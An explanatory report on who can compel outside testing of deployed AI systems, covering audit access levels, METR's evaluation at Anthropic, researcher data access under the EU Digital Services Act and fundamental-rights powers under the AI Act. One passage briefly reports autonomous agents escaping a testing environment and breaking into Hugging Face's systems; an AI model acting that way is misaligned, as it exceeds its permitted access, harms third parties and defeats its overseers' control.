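# Who can require a test of a deployed AI system, and what access they get

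## What it takes to start a test that the developer did not choose

An outside test of an AI system, often called an audit or an evaluation, is run by someone other than the system's developer. Academics, regulators, journalists and nonprofit groups run these tests to learn whether a system discriminates or deceives its users, and to check its developer's claims. Most of these tests go ahead only if the developer allows them, but a few laws create exceptions. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act opens some data from the largest online platforms to researchers. The EU's AI Act gives powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Drug regulators have held comparable powers over pharmaceutical companies for much longer. These laws differ widely in their details, but they share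 six parts, which an invented case can illustrate.

### The six parts of a request

Suppose a national equality body, a public office that deals with discrimination, starts hearing from women who applied for jobs at several companies. The companies all use the same CV-screening tool, which scores each CV and passes only the best-scoring applicants on to the employer. The women have heard that the tool rejects women more often than men. The equality body writes to the vendor, which developed the tool and licenses it to employers, but the vendor declines to discuss it.

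Before the vendor has to do anything more, someone must settle who is requesting the test and on what grounds, who decides on the request, what access is granted, who runs the test, and who sees the result.

The requester is the person or body that asks for a test or for data, in this case the equality body. Laws that bind developers tend to limit who can make such a request. An equality body may qualify where a rejected applicant, a trade union or a newspaper does not, even if the newspaper has better evidence.

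The requester also needs a ground for requesting the test. Complaints from applicants might be enough under one law, while another requires a research plan or a suspected breach of a particular duty. This is awkward for the equality body, which wants a test because it cannot yet prove anything. It could never start one if the rules required proof first.

A gatekeeper is the authority or court that decides whether a request, such as one from an equality body, becomes binding on the vendor. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the word differently, for certain big platforms.) Without a gatekeeper, the vendor can reply to the request but isn't bound by it. With one, the request can become a trigger, meaning an event or request that legally starts a test or a release of data. An accident can also be a trigger, but much depends on how the law describes it. In a recent example from *Audits Need Access,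 Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's reporting duty did not apply, because it covers only narrowly defined incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk.

If the gatekeeper agrees to the request, it must also decide what access the vendor has to give, which could range from a login to the tool's source code.

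The equality body could run the test itself, hire a specialist, leave it to a regulator with a laboratory, or tell the vendor to test its own product and report back. Sometimes the people who write a test do not run it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published documents record no model run by Kenya. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over what the test runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had only design authority never achieved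 more than partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the study relies on what those projects published. Still, the equality body could easily end up in the same position, with a well-designed test that only the vendor's engineers can run.

Finally, somebody decides who sees the result. The equality body might receive the full findings on condition that it keeps them confidential. The rejected applicants, who would need those findings to bring a claim, might then never learn what the test found.

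### What the equality body could look at

With black-box access, the equality body can only send inputs to the tool and see the outputs. It could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. If the scores fall when the name is a woman's, that is direct evidence about this tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for much the same reason, describing the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The results are faithful only if the vendor has connected the testers to the version that employers use. Black-box access also cannot show why the scores fall. The tool may have learned from the past decisions of employers who preferred men, or there may be another cause.

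Internal access means access to a system's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its code, its training data or its internal computations. Here the equality body could find out whether the vendor trained the tool on those past hiring decisions, but not how many women the tool has turned away since or where each employer set the cut-off score. Researchers often divide internal access more finely. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) use "white-box" for access to a system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" for access to information about how a developer built and deployed it, including code, data and findings from the developer's own evaluations. They conclude that both allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

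Operating data are records of what the system did in real use, such as logs, decisions and complaints. They could show how often the tool rejected women and men last year, but could not show on their own that sex caused any difference, because the women and men may also have differed in experience or applied for different jobs.

A more basic problem is that operating data may not exist. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), information about real-world use is found at the organizations that deploy AI tools, and often nobody collects it. This tends to be true even when a developer deploys its own system. For the CV tool, the vendor might have the scores and the employers might know whom they hired, but neither might have recorded which applicants were women.

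Auditors may have more useful things to ask for than deeper access to a model. When Goyal and colleagues simulated audits on small classifiers, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than depth of access for measuring a gap between two groups.

### Documents, data and tests are separate powers

A legal right to "information" about an AI system usually gives the requester much less than a right to test it. The powers to obtain documents, obtain data and require a test are separate, and a requester can hold one without the others.

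A power to get documents would give the equality body the tool's technical description, the vendor's risk assessment and any bias tests the vendor has already run. These can be very informative, but they may not cover the point at issue, since a vendor that never compared women with men has no comparison to hand over. If the vendor did make one, it chose the CVs, the measure and the pass mark. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* quotes the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" as a description of evaluations limited to what a developer chooses to show.

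With a power to get data, the equality body could analyze the tool's past decisions itself instead of accepting the vendor's analysis. But it could study only decisions the tool has already made. If hardly any women applied for engineering jobs through the tool, the body could learn little from the records about how it treats women engineers.

The power to require a test removes that limit. The testers can make up applicants, for example a hundred women engineers, each paired with a man who is otherwise identical, or the same CV with and without a year of parental leave. Using this power also requires the most from everyone involved. The testers need a working copy of the right version or a live connection to it, enough time to repeat anything that gives an odd result, and someone who knows how to do the work. A vendor can satisfy a request for documents by sending a file, but it may have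 to cooperate with a test for weeks.

### Why consent is the default

Where no law applies, a tester depends on the developer for nearly everything, most obviously an account. People reach most commercial AI systems through an account that the developer can close under terms of service that it wrote. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise outside researchers not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research, to make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and not to limit research because it might go against the company's interests. Without such promises, a company can do the things they guard against. The equality body is worse off because the vendor sells only to employers, so the public cannot get an account. The body would have to borrow an employer's login, quite possibly in breach of the employer's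 licence.

The developer also controls which version the testers get. The rejected applicants care about the production system, which is the version of an AI system that ordinary users or affected people encounter, with its filters, settings and instructions. The developer can update that version halfway through a test or give the testers a different one.

When evaluators work inside a company, an agreement between the two sides normally sets the terms, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The developer has to sign this agreement before the evaluators can rely on it, and it usually also governs publication. Clear access rights in the agreement make the developer less likely to restrict access once a review is underway, or to stop the evaluators from following up a worrying finding.

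Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving access. Goyal and colleagues note that access can expose trade secrets and personal information, and that even ordinary query access can let outsiders extract training data or train a rival model on the answers. The CV vendor may well hold thousands of people's employment histories, which it should not give to anyone who asks. But the company itself judges whether its reason is good enough, and it has an interest in the outcome.

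A developer can refuse even a government's request to test a model. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (September 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Developers that do agree to outside scrutiny may limit it tightly. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

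Assessors who want to see a company's next model need to stay on good terms with that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this may put implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access. This pressure is hard to measure because there is no record of the findings that assessors decide not to pursue.

### METR at Anthropic

A developer that consents to outside testing can give evaluators extensive access, but it can also limit that access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see the material and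 share evidence and conclusions with the public.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it a private version of a company risk report and extensive other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). An unsigned news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Few outsiders get this much access to a leading AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

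Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a safeguard because the public might not otherwise know that anything was missing. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic midway dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

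Developers who consent to a test do not always redact this much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies made no further redactions that were important to its conclusions. No third party controlled METR's access in either the pilot or the later assessment, so the limits were whatever METR and the companies had agreed.

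The redactions soon led to a request from outside that agreement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026. White (2026) wrote that the missing material was too commercially sensitive to share, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish material does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. In his letter, he asked for a confidential copy by December 11 but did not mention any power to compel Anthropic to provide one.

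## Researchers and platform data under the Digital Services Act

On paper, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a researcher who wants unpublished data from a company such as Google or TikTok apply to a regulator. The regulator decides whether to approve the application and can order the company to give the researcher access.

Article 40 applies only to very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates a service as such once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* put the total at 28 at the end of August 2026. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and the shopping service Temu. The vendor of the CV-screening tool sells to employers and would never reach the threshold, so the Act would not help the women whom the tool rejected.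 But some designated services now include generative AI, and the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026.

The research must concern what the Act calls systemic risks in the EU, or the measures a platform has taken against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children.

### Who can apply

Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that supervises the Act and vets researchers. Before a coordinator can order a platform to release data, each researcher on the application must meet seven conditions. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, lists them. The researchers must:

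- belong to a research organization;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal data, and describe how they will do it;
- show that they need the data, for the period they ask for, and that the request is proportionate to the research;
- plan the research for the purposes the Act allows, which are studying systemic risks and assessing the platform's measures against them;
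- commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The definition of a research organization comes from EU copyright law. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), in which Ireland's media regulator answers applicants' questions, explains that the definition may include civil society organizations that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. A freelance journalist would need an affiliation with such an organization. Disclosing a commercial interest in the project does not make a researcher eligible, because researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

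Vetted status lasts for one project only. A team has to apply again to reuse the data for a different study or to bring in a new colleague.

### From application to order

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure and took effect on October 29, 2025. Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They describe the data they want, the research they plan, the risks to privacy and security, and the safeguards they propose. If they want personal data, they must also identify a legal basis for using it under EU data protection law. If the data is available elsewhere, they must justify asking the platform for it, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable.

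The delegated act requires each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, because it is hard to ask for data without knowing what a company keeps. Researchers can also request data that the catalogue leaves out. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial in a conference talk that Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (2026).

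Researchers can send the application to the coordinator in their research organization's country or to the one in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment. The coordinator in the platform's country always makes the decision, while the researchers' home coordinator only makes an initial assessment and forwards the file. For most of the big platforms, the deciding coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland, which expects so many applications that it encourages researchers in the EU to start with their home coordinator.

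The deciding regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to either send the platform a reasoned request, which is a binding formal request that states its grounds, or tell the lead researcher why it could not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The reasoned request states when the platform must provide access, when access ends, and the conditions under which the researchers will work. The regulator also publishes an overview on the portal, so later applicants can see what kind of request has succeeded.

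### What the platform can object to

After receiving a reasoned request, the platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also suggest another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

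Under these rules, a platform has less freedom to refuse access than an AI developer has when an evaluator simply asks for it. Under the European Commission's delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions on how researchers access the data.

A platform that disagrees with the regulator's decision has five working days to request mediation. The regulator may decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 working days, at the platform's expense. The regulator may invite the researcher to join. Mediation cannot force the regulator to change its decision, which stands if mediation fails.

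If everyone used the full time allowed, the assessment would take 16 weeks, the amendment stage about four and the mediation 13, so a researcher could wait almost eight months. The platform can also go to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note from an Irish law firm, advises that a platform may need to use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act if it believes a researcher is entitled to no data, and that the time limits for this are tight.

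### Working with the data

The regulator decides how researchers will access the data. The platform might send them files or give them access through an interface. For more sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system in which researchers can analyze the data but not take it away. The operator of this environment must provide enough computing power for the project and keep logs of who accessed what. The platform may be the operator, in which case researchers would study the company on its own computers and it would log their access.

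Under the delegated act, the platform cannot stop researchers from using standard analytical tools or impose storage and deletion rules that would hinder the research, unless the reasoned request provides for such restrictions. It must also supply documentation such as codebooks, which explain what each field in a dataset means, and changelogs, which record what the platform changed and when. These can help researchers notice if a dataset is incomplete or distorted.

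The researchers must make their results public, and neither Article 40 nor the delegated act gives the platform a right to redact them, such as METR's agreement gave Anthropic. The regulator can, however, consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement when it sets the conditions. The researchers may not share the underlying data, even with a scientific journal's reviewers, so anyone who wanted to check the analysis would also have to go through the whole application procedure.

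The regulator can also end access early if it finds that a researcher no longer meets the seven conditions. It may open an investigation itself or act on information from a third party, and it must let the researcher respond before it decides.

### Public data and the fine against X

Article 40(12) creates a simpler right to data that is publicly accessible on a platform, such as public posts. A study of how a false story spreads may need millions of posts, and platforms often block automated collection. Researchers apply directly to the platform for this data, and no regulator can make the request for them. They must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, data security and necessity, but they do not need to belong to a research organization.

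Under this arrangement, the company is the first to decide on requests to study it. This worked badly at X, formerly Twitter, which the Commission fined €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of the Act, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers under Article 40(12). A committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision a few weeks later. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision in detail.

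For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of applications. The company mentioned only three employees who worked on the requests, all part-time. It would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on a different one. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that had failed to get data from X, so he is not a neutral reader. But the account of X's process is based on internal company documents that the Commission had reviewed.

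In the decision, the Commission also took a position on several disputed points of law. X had steered rejected applicants toward paid access, and the access it offered researchers was the same as a commercial package costing $5,000 a month or more. The Commission found that such costs unlawfully restrict research, particularly when the platform offers no dedicated alternative. It also found that X could not reject researchers for lacking an affiliation or for being outside the EU, and that X had read "systemic risks" too narrowly. In its view, a study of elections around the world can qualify if it helps to explain threats to elections in the EU.

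Most importantly for outside testers, the Commission rejected X's contractual ban on scraping (automatically collecting data from a website). Eligible researchers can scrape public data without asking first. X may still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify. The Commission told X to draw up an action plan by mid-April 2026.

Snurblog, a media researcher's blog, reports that X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications for data access, while TikTok approved about three quarters of those it received.

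### A right to data is not a right to experiment

Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms benefit from this gap because they can take the word to mean only aggregated, anonymized figures in datasets they have already prepared. The regulator Coimisiún na Meán, however, accepts requests for any type of data, as long as the application meets the conditions. The delegated act's examples include people's profiles and viewing histories, the data behind recommendations and advertising, and information about how a platform moderates content.

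One of the examples is the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives one group of users a new version of a feature while another group keeps the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Platforms run these tests all the time. The results are valuable to outsiders because random assignment lets them tell whether the feature caused a difference, which they often cannot do with ordinary operating data. According to Weller, researchers specifically asked for this kind of data when the EU was working out the rules.

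But the company chose what to test for its own reasons. Suppose a video platform has tested whether a new recommendation system makes teenagers watch for longer. A researcher could request the results. But a researcher who wants to know whether the system makes teenagers more anxious may have nothing to request if the platform never asked them about anxiety. Under the delegated act, the absence of data is a possible reason for amending a request.

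Article 40 gives researchers the power to obtain data and some documents, but not to require a test. It does not oblige a platform to run a new experiment for a researcher, switch off a feature for some of its users, or provide a copy of its system for testing.

Article 40(3) gives regulators a power that researchers do not have. The Commission, or the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform is established, can require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. They cannot use this power to make the platform run other tests.

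### What happened to the first applications

The European Commission had counted 49 applications for vetted access by May 19, 2026. Most concerned social media, and AI features were among the common topics, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said at a conference on September 16, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, that regulators had not approved any applications. Her remark, which Bruns wrote down, is not an official figure, but it fits the published accounts from earlier in the year. Matheson, writing some time after February, noted that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to issue a reasoned request.

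*If at first you don’t succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes a rejected request for TikTok data. The two researchers and a colleague wanted to study how money from influencer marketing and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for unpublished material such as TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and content that users had reported.

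Three researchers at Dutch universities applied for platform data through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. According to the regulator, the team had not proved its affiliation, its independence from commercial interests, or its ability to keep the data secure. The team also had not justified the data and periods it asked for, or explained clearly enough what it would publish and how that would protect people's personal data.

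The affiliation problem is the most surprising, since all three applicants had full-time university jobs. Their supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had assumed Dutch administrative law would apply because they applied in the Netherlands, but the Dutch regulator gave only a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. They also applied before much of the guidance existed. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported new Irish guidance for applicants the day after the rejection.

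One rejection doesn't explain why none of the other 48 applications had succeeded. Some teams may have made similar mistakes, and others may still have been answering questions, since Weller said regulators go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval. But the normal limit was supposed to be 80 working days, and applications made in the first week had passed it by the end of February.

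### How much researchers should have to prove

Goanta and Iamnitchi write that Article 40 involves "an incredibly high burden of proof". They prepared their application like a research grant proposal, but now advise others to treat it as a legal filing by the whole university and involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security specialists from the start. Researchers at two universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable if the data leaks. A large university can probably manage this, but a small nonprofit may have none of these people, even though the law allows it to apply.

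There are good reasons to demand a lot of researchers. A person's viewing history can reveal their health, religion or sexuality, and they have not agreed to let a researcher see it. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, got data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. A platform can also challenge the regulator's order in court, so the regulator needs a file strong enough to defend it. Despite their own rejection, Goanta and Iamnitchi say that as citizens they would be disappointed if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

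The platforms also made the privacy argument when the EU was preparing the rules, claiming that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. That makes the companies less credible on privacy, but the data is still private.

The burden makes sense for individual viewing histories, but much less for the totals from an A/B test, which might show only that one group of a million users clicked on fewer news links than another. The Act allows for this distinction because researchers have to meet the security requirements "corresponding to each request", and a regulator could reasonably ask for less protection when the data identifies nobody. Trade secrets might still be a concern. Asking applicants to translate documents in the wrong language would have protected users just as well as counting the language against them.

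### Google's AI Overviews

One of the earliest applications concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the links in its search results. News publishers worry that people will read the summary and never visit the sites that did the reporting. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch announced that it had applied for data on how many people go on to other websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It sent the request to the German regulator in October 2025, in the first week of the new rules.

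AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have received the data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said on September 4 that the group was "already using" its vetted access to investigate the summaries, but the AlgorithmWatch press release behind that statement only announces a request. Less than two weeks later, Weller said that regulators had not approved any applications. The most likely explanation is that Vermeulen and Lemoine mistook an application for an approval.

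Even if Google's records showed that people click on fewer links when a summary appears, the summary might not be the cause. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which people could already answer from the search page without clicking. Results from an A/B test in which Google randomly withheld summaries would be much better evidence, if Google has run one and measured clicks.

AlgorithmWatch found errors in Google's search summaries without any special access. When it searched for information about the German government in September 2025, several summaries named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, although he had left office months earlier. By late October, its searches on political topics were producing fewer summaries. The group could not tell from these outside tests whether Google was responding to a complaint or had changed the system for some other reason.

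An alliance of German nonprofits and media organizations, including AlgorithmWatch, filed the complaint, asking the German regulator to act against Google's AI Overviews. Italian newspaper publishers made a similar complaint to their own regulator, which passed it to the European Commission. Complainants receive no data, and the authorities decide whether to act. But publishers can complain without being vetted researchers, and the Commission can then use its own powers to demand data and explanations from Google.

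### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers will then be able to request OpenAI's internal data, as they can with Google's or TikTok's. If a team applied in early January, the 80 working days would run until about the end of April.

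The search engine label is a little odd, because many people use ChatGPT without searching. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these users are only part of ChatGPT's user base there. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a breakup may get an answer without the model consulting any website. It is unclear whether the new duties cover that conversation.

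It is unclear whether the Act covers ChatGPT's chat function when it does not search the web. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and a chat without web access does not do this. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging service, which suggests that one part of an app can stay outside the rules. But OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine, who have argued since 2023 that the Act could cover ChatGPT, think there is a case for counting the chat function as one of these. They treat this as an open question.

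Under the narrow reading, researchers could probably request data on how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources, which would help to show whether it favors some publishers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even under this reading, outsiders could examine the underlying model quite broadly, because its design and training affect the information that search users see. But a team studying how ChatGPT responds to people who mention suicide would want records of ordinary chats. If chat counts as a related system, the team could at least apply for them. These records are some of the most private data that any company holds, so the regulator would have good reason to insist on strict safeguards.

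Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers without vetted status to have a right to whatever is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. Unlike posts on a social network, ChatGPT's answers do not exist until someone types a question, and Article 40(12) does not specify whether an answer generated for a researcher counts as publicly accessible data. If it does, the Commission's reasoning about scraping in the X decision would make it hard for OpenAI to forbid qualified researchers from sending thousands of questions and collecting the answers. The researchers would then have a legal right to something very close to black-box testing, without OpenAI's consent.

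## Fundamental-rights authorities and high-risk systems under Article 77 of the AI Act

Unlike the Digital Services Act, the EU's AI Act covers tools like the CV-screening tool that rejected the women. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Article 77 gives certain public bodies a right to documents about AI systems. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has broken the law on fundamental rights, these bodies can also ask for a test. Researchers cannot do this under the Digital Services Act.

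The market surveillance authority, rather than the fundamental-rights authorities, runs the test. It is the national regulator that polices AI systems on the market.

### Who is on the lists

National public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights, including anti-discrimination law, can use the powers in Article 77. Each EU country had to publish a list of its bodies by November 2, 2024. Ireland named nine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*, including the Data Protection Commission, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the Ombudsman for Children and the Environmental Protection Agency. Austria's list, on Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act* page, includes the data protection authority and the national ombudsman board. Portugal's *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights under Article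 77* includes the communications regulator. Italy and Hungary had not named any bodies by May 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*.

The lists differ partly because the wording of Article 77 is vague. In their legal commentary *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) ask whether the article covers only bodies that EU law requires, such as equality bodies, or any public body that protects a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They prefer the broader reading, which would include consumer authorities. Since each government draws up its own list, a consumer authority might qualify in one country but not in another.

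Being on the list does not widen a body's remit. As Digital Austria explains, a consumer authority still cannot take up a labour-law case. Article 77 gives listed bodies a right but does not oblige them to use it.

Individuals, trade unions, charities and newspapers cannot use Article 77. Under Article 85, they can complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to order a test. To get a test under Article 77, the rejected applicants would first have to persuade the equality body to take up their case.

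### From documents to a test

Suppose the vendor releases a redesigned version of its CV tool in 2028, when the Act's duties for hiring tools will apply. The vendor will have to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the tool, including how it measured potentially discriminatory effects. The tool will also have to log events automatically, and employers will have to keep those logs for at least six months.

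The equality body first requests the documents. These might settle the matter, for instance if the vendor's own tests found that women score lower than equally qualified men. But the vendor might have reported only how often the tool agreed with experienced recruiters, without separate figures for women and men.

At that point the equality body can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a test. The authority must then "organise testing of the high-risk AI system through technical means" within a reasonable time and with the equality body's close involvement.

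The equality body can make this request without proof of discrimination, but it needs to show that the documents are "insufficient to ascertain" whether discrimination has occurred.

The article does not define "insufficient". The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) proposed a definition in a letter to the Irish government, *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025). Documents would be insufficient if they leave out or obscure facts needed to assess a breach, such as where the data came from or how error rates differ between groups, or if a rights lawyer without technical training cannot understand them. Article 77 has no rule for cases where the market surveillance authority thinks the documents were sufficient. The words "shall organise" suggest that the authority cannot simply refuse a properly reasoned request, but the article sets out no appeal for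 an equality body whose request is refused.

The equality body also has no stated right to choose the test. It would probably want to submit paired CVs from women and men, while the authority might prefer to repeat the vendor's accuracy tests. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that Article 77 does not refer to the Act's rules on real-world testing. This suggests to them that a rights body can request any type of test, though it may not get the one it requests.

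The rights body's role in a test therefore depends largely on what "close involvement" means. The European Commission issued a first interpretative note on these bodies in October 2024, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors’ role under EU’s AI Act*, and was revising it a year later. According to IHREC, the revised draft would have the market surveillance authority consult the rights body on the test plan, work with a contact person there during the test, and share detailed outputs and conclusions with the body. IHREC wanted the rights body involved at every stage. Even under IHREC's version, the equality body could have less control than the Kenyan researchers in the 2025 testing exercise, who wrote their own tasks.

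### The July 2026 amendment

Under the original Article 77, a rights body could request documents directly from the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) or the deployer (the organization that uses it), because the article did not specify whom to ask. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, closed this direct route. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. No rights body could have used the direct route before then, because the Article 77 powers were not due to start until August 2, six days after the amendment took effect.

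Some official pages still show the old wording, including the European Commission's *Article 77* page, which has a notice that the amendment has changed it.

| | Original Article 77 | Amended Article 77 |
|---|---|---|
| What a rights body can request | Documentation created or maintained under the Act | Information or documentation created or maintained under the Act |
| Which systems the documents can concern | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | No such limit |
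| Who receives the request for documents | Not specified; the rights body only had to inform the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority |
| What that authority must do | Nothing specified | Grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, sent electronically |
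| Cooperation | No general duty in this article | Close cooperation and mutual assistance |
| Testing | Reasoned request to the market surveillance authority | Unchanged |

Rights bodies may now request more than the market surveillance authority's own files. The clumsy phrase "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority" could be taken to limit requests to those files, but the next paragraph requires the authority to grant access "including by requesting such information or documentation from the provider or the deployer".

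Rights bodies had opposed the new route when the Commission proposed it. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of human rights institutions, published a joint statement in March 2026. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent it to the Dutch senate with its own *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The two networks expected delays, feared that market surveillance authorities would filter information, and did not want to depend on another regulator's capacity and willingness to act. They also saw a possible conflict with a 2024 EU directive that gives equality bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred.

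The main argument for a single channel is efficiency. Ireland alone has nine listed bodies, so a vendor could receive several letters about the same tool. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed a central contact point because it would reduce the burden on companies. But their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) also warned that routing every request through one authority might be less efficient. Both wanted that authority to forward requests without judging whether they were necessary or proportionate.

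The final text partly addresses the critics' concerns. Market surveillance authorities must act without undue delay, and the article now states that it does not affect the powers or independence of rights bodies. But it does not limit the authorities to forwarding requests. They must grant access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", and one condition is that the rights body needs the material for its work. An authority could reasonably conclude that it has to check whether that condition is met.

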